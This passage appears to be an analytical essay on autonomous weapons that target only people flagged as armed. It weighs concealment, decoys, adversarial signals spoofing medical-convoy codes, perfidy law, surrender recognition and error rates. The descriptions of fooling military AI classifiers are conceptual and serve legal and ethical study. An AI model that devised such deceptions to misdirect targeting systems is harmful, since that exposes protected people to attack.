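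Someone may also want the robot to attack a particular place. Canning proposed that machines should target only other machines. In reply, Sharkey asks what would happen if an enemy put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital, and who would take responsibility for the deaths. He also doubts that a machine could reliably tell weapons from other objects, and imagines it killing a little girl who holds out her ice cream to share.

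Some responses to the rule are harmless. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) considers a narrower version in which a machine may attack only forces that are firing their weapons. He expects troops to stop firing whenever the machine comes within range, and thinks they would be entitled to do so. A machine that stops enemy fire by being nearby would be militarily useful, though it could not attack troops who were moving into position.

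The robot in the town might likewise persuade people to leave their weapons at home. That would be a success, but as more people disarmed, the remaining alarms would become less reliable and the case for firing at anyone the detector flagged would weaken. If 60 of the 100 armed people disarmed and the rest carried their weapons openly, the detector would flag 36 armed people and about 100 unarmed ones, so only 26% of its alarms would be correct.

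### Which deceptions the law forbids

Deception in war is lawful unless it is perfidious or breaks a specific rule, as Price (2020) explains. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage and decoys among its examples of lawful ruses, so an army may paint its tanks, lay tyres on its bombers and set up inflatable launchers.

Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. Article 37 of the protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Fighters commit perfidy if they pretend to surrender and then open fire, or pose as civilians to get close enough to kill. A false surrender exploits the enemy's willingness to obey the law, whereas camouflage only leads the enemy to think there is nothing to attack. If false surrenders became common, soldiers would have reason to stop accepting surrenders.

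A weapon-only rule is hard to fit into this distinction because it protects people whom the law does not. An enemy soldier is normally a lawful target with or without a rifle. A uniformed soldier who hides a rifle from the robot and later fires on a patrol has exploited a restriction that the robot's owner chose to adopt. This is probably not perfidy, because the soldier has not pretended to have legal protection. It would be perfidy if the soldier had also posed as a civilian in order to attack. The law therefore does little to discourage much of the concealment that the rule rewards.

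Giving lookalikes to civilians is not perfidy either, since it makes people look less protected than they are. It may break other rules, such as the ban on using civilians as shields. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of inputs designed to fool military AI, proposes that legal responsibility pass to whoever creates the deception when the harm is foreseeable. Someone who hands out objects that draw the robot's fire can foresee harm. But the army that sent the robot may also have known that people could fool it, so it is not obvious that the army's own responsibility should disappear.

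Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine, because Article 37 speaks of "confidence" and of leading an enemy to "believe" something. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, discusses a case devised by the legal scholar Boothby, in which an enemy shows a white flag to a weapon programmed to hold fire for one, then attacks. A person operating the weapon remotely has been deceived in the ordinary sense, but if the weapon acts alone, there may be nobody who believed the enemy was surrendering.

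The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which Velenczei wrote with Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik, argues that this should make no difference. In its example, a convoy of uncrewed vehicles transmits the codes of a medical mission. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as protected and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases attack drones that kill people. Velenczei, White and Kwik think the software has relied on the signal in every way that matters, because it held fire as the law requires. They count the deception as perfidy if the people who designed or directed the convoy intended to exploit that restraint and the attack harmed people.

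Their main argument is that if such tricks were lawful, the armies whose machines most reliably spared medical convoys would be the easiest to attack, and would therefore have a motive to weaken that safeguard. This is a strong reason to read the law broadly, although no court seems to have decided such a case. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, and both dispute how much harm the prohibition requires.

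The boundary between perfidy and camouflage is hardest to draw for adversarial examples. An attacker might broadcast a signal that people would take for random noise but the enemy's software would classify as a medical convoy. The authors would still treat this as perfidy if the attacker meant to exploit the convoy's protected status. If similar noise made the software classify a tank as a rock, it would be closer to camouflage. Both signals might look meaningless to an investigator, who would need to know how the enemy's software classified each one and what the attacker intended.

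A machine also has difficulty telling a real surrender from a false one. Sparrow points out that if it always holds fire when someone raises their hands, fighters can surrender whenever it approaches and resume fighting when it leaves. Fighters who surrender honestly may also return to fighting, because the machine probably can't take prisoners. If no human troops arrive to do so, Sparrow thinks the fighters may legitimately rejoin the war after a reasonable time, which could look exactly like perfidy from the air.

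### When every weapon is recognised

Suppose that the detector becomes perfect and nobody can fool it. The robot then flags the 100 armed people in the town and no one else. Whether it may attack them depends on who they are:

- 60 are enemy fighters who are able to fight
- 10 are enemy fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender
- 20 are civilians who carry guns for protection or by custom
- 10 are police officers, whom the law normally treats as civilians

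Only the 60 are lawful targets, so four in ten of the robot's correct alarms would lead it to attack someone the law protects.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Peacekeepers and neutral troops may also be in the area. As Article 36 summarises the law, an army may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, people with a continuous combat role in an organised armed group, and civilians, but civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Carrying a gun is evidence that a person belongs to one of these groups, but it is not itself a legal ground for attack. Article 36 therefore argues that detecting a firearm would not make its holder a valid target, even if the machine also took account of clothing, gestures and location.

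A robot that follows a weapon-only rule would also spare some lawful targets, such as a general with no sidearm or a soldier operating a radio, who may be more important than a sentry with a rifle.

Deception makes the mismatch worse because the people with most reason to hide their weapons are the fighters. Suppose that, with the original imperfect detector, the 60 able fighters hide their weapons and the other 40 armed people carry theirs openly:

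- fighters flagged: 30% of 60 = 18
- other armed people flagged: 90% of 40 = 36
- unarmed people flagged: 99

Only 18 of the 153 alarms, or 12%, are now for lawful targets. The detector correctly identifies a weapon in 54 of the alarms, but in two-thirds of those cases the robot may not attack the person carrying it. The detector flags civilians who carry guns openly at three times the rate at which it flags fighters who hide theirs.

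Sensors give little help with the ten fighters who have stopped fighting. Sparrow suggests recognising enemy troops by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. But a wounded soldier lying on a rifle would fit this profile, as would a soldier who had just dropped a rifle and raised both hands, or a child standing next to a soldier. Sparrow uses the profile to show that finding armed people may be feasible, but argues that recognising surrender is much harder. The signals of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and their meaning depends on what the person intends.

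An unconscious soldier may give no signal. Sparrow notes that it may be extremely hard for a computer to distinguish a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. A human observer can use context, such as a burning vehicle nearby or comrades who have gone on without the soldier, though people also get this wrong.

Aiming at the weapon and not its holder avoids some of these problems, but people are usually close to weapons. Sparrow argues that even a low-energy strike on a tank's gun or an aircraft's missile rails could kill the crew, and that a strike on a ship's guns could breach the hull. He calls non-lethal weapons "sub-lethal" because rubber bullets and heat beams can also kill. To judge whether a strike would harm too many civilians, the robot would also have to detect unarmed people, including children. The dangerous error in that task is missing someone, and a robot with an excellent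 weapon detector could still fail to detect a family beside a launcher.

### Compared with soldiers and police

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people are also deceived, and Sharkey's own examples support them. He recounts a report by the journalist Seymour Hersh that operators of an American Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and launched a missile. The missile killed three people, who later reports said were local men collecting scrap metal. In the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put many people on an American assassination list to cancel gambling debts or settle family quarrels. They used false information to deceive people, as someone might use a planted weapon to deceive the robot.

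In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) add that panic and vengeance make soldiers' mistakes worse, and that machines might fire with more precision and control. Police have similar weaknesses. In the simulated call, a false report of a gun made officers more likely to shoot a man holding a phone.

This reply defeats the argument that an army should never use a weapon it knows an enemy can deceive, since that would rule out soldiers too. Whether it justifies the robot depends on what the robot is compared with. Sparrow distinguishes three standards: how well soldiers actually perform, how well a soldier who makes every reasonable effort would perform, and near perfection. He rejects the idea that beating the average soldier is enough. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters is not excused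 because others kill three. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would disagree and choose the robot if it killed fewer civilians.

No published tests seem to compare soldiers and weapon detectors on the same deceptive scenes, so even the lower standard is hard to apply. Average error rates would also not show how mistakes spread. If a trick fools one soldier in five, it will fool about two of ten soldiers who encounter it separately. But if it fools one robot, it will probably fool ten others running the same software in similar conditions, and the enemy will keep using it. Some tricks, such as a good replica, fool soldiers just as consistently, but soldiers can warn each other, wait, or ask the person to put the object down.

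A human check helps only if the person has other evidence and enough time to use it. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) say the international debate about human control has been slow to take account of adversarial attacks, and they want it to do so.

### When holding fire is the safer mistake

Another reply is that a miss makes the robot hold fire, which is often better than shooting the wrong person. This is largely true of concealment. In the town, hiding weapons raises the number of armed people the robot leaves alone from 10 to 70, while the number of unarmed people it flags stays at 99. But this reply doesn't address the risk to those 99 people, or to the 200 people with lookalikes.

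A missed weapon can also lead to harm, if the hidden gunman goes on to shoot someone. Holding fire is much less safe when the robot is the only defence than when others can still stop him. After such an attack, the robot's operators would be under pressure to lower the threshold, which would put more unarmed people at risk.

The reply works best when the detector can only veto an attack that a person has already chosen. Mark Gubrud makes a similar point in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay for ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. He opposes autonomous weapons but concedes that a missile able to abort when it fails to recognise its target would be better than one that can't, even if it sometimes made mistakes.

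Suppose that officers in the town select 50 people for attack on other evidence, and that 40 of them are armed. If the robot also has to detect a weapon before firing, it will attack 36 of the armed people and, on average, 0.1 of the 10 unarmed ones. Concealment lowers the 36 to 12. Lookalikes could raise the 0.1, but not above the 10 that the robot would have attacked without the detector. Deception can therefore remove the protection that the detector gives unarmed people, but it can't leave them worse off than they would be without a detector, provided that the officers don't choose targets more carelessly because they expect the detector to correct them.

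### Launchers in empty country

The case for a weapon-only rule is much stronger for large military equipment far from civilians. Suppose the detector scans 10,000 objects in a desert instead of 10,000 people, and 100 of the objects are missile launchers. The enemy camouflages the launchers and sets out 200 inflatable copies. If the error rates are the same, still only 9% of the alarms are right, but the 297 false alarms are for rocks and inflatables. Strikes on these waste the attacker's missiles but kill nobody. The enemy still gains from deception, although it has to pay for the decoys.

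Sparrow accepts that machines can already distinguish military from civilian targets reliably in some settings, such as submarine warfare, combat between aircraft, and attacks on air defences or tanks in a limited area. Anderson and colleagues report that the advanced systems in use mostly defend against other machines where civilians face little risk, under human operators who can override them.

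Surrender is also easier to recognise in some of these settings. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, and Sparrow thinks a machine might learn to recognise this. Aircraft in combat have no widely accepted way to surrender. But a warship that is sinking and can no longer fight may look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

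The reply depends on the area staying free of civilians. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal. If the signal is not on its list of friendly radars, Harpy dives at the source. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. This hardly matters in an empty desert, but an enemy who knows how Harpy works has a reason to move radars into a town.

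The reply is also weaker for weapons that operate for a long time. When a torpedo reaches its target within minutes, there is little opportunity for a ship to surrender or a ferry to enter the area. If a machine spends weeks searching for targets, there is plenty of time for either to happen, and the person who launched it will not have checked whether the ship it eventually attacks is still a lawful target.

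An army could try to keep an area empty by ordering civilians to leave. Some will stay because they are ill, have nowhere to go or never hear the order. Article 36 warns that people found in such a zone may have to show that they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to show that they are targets.
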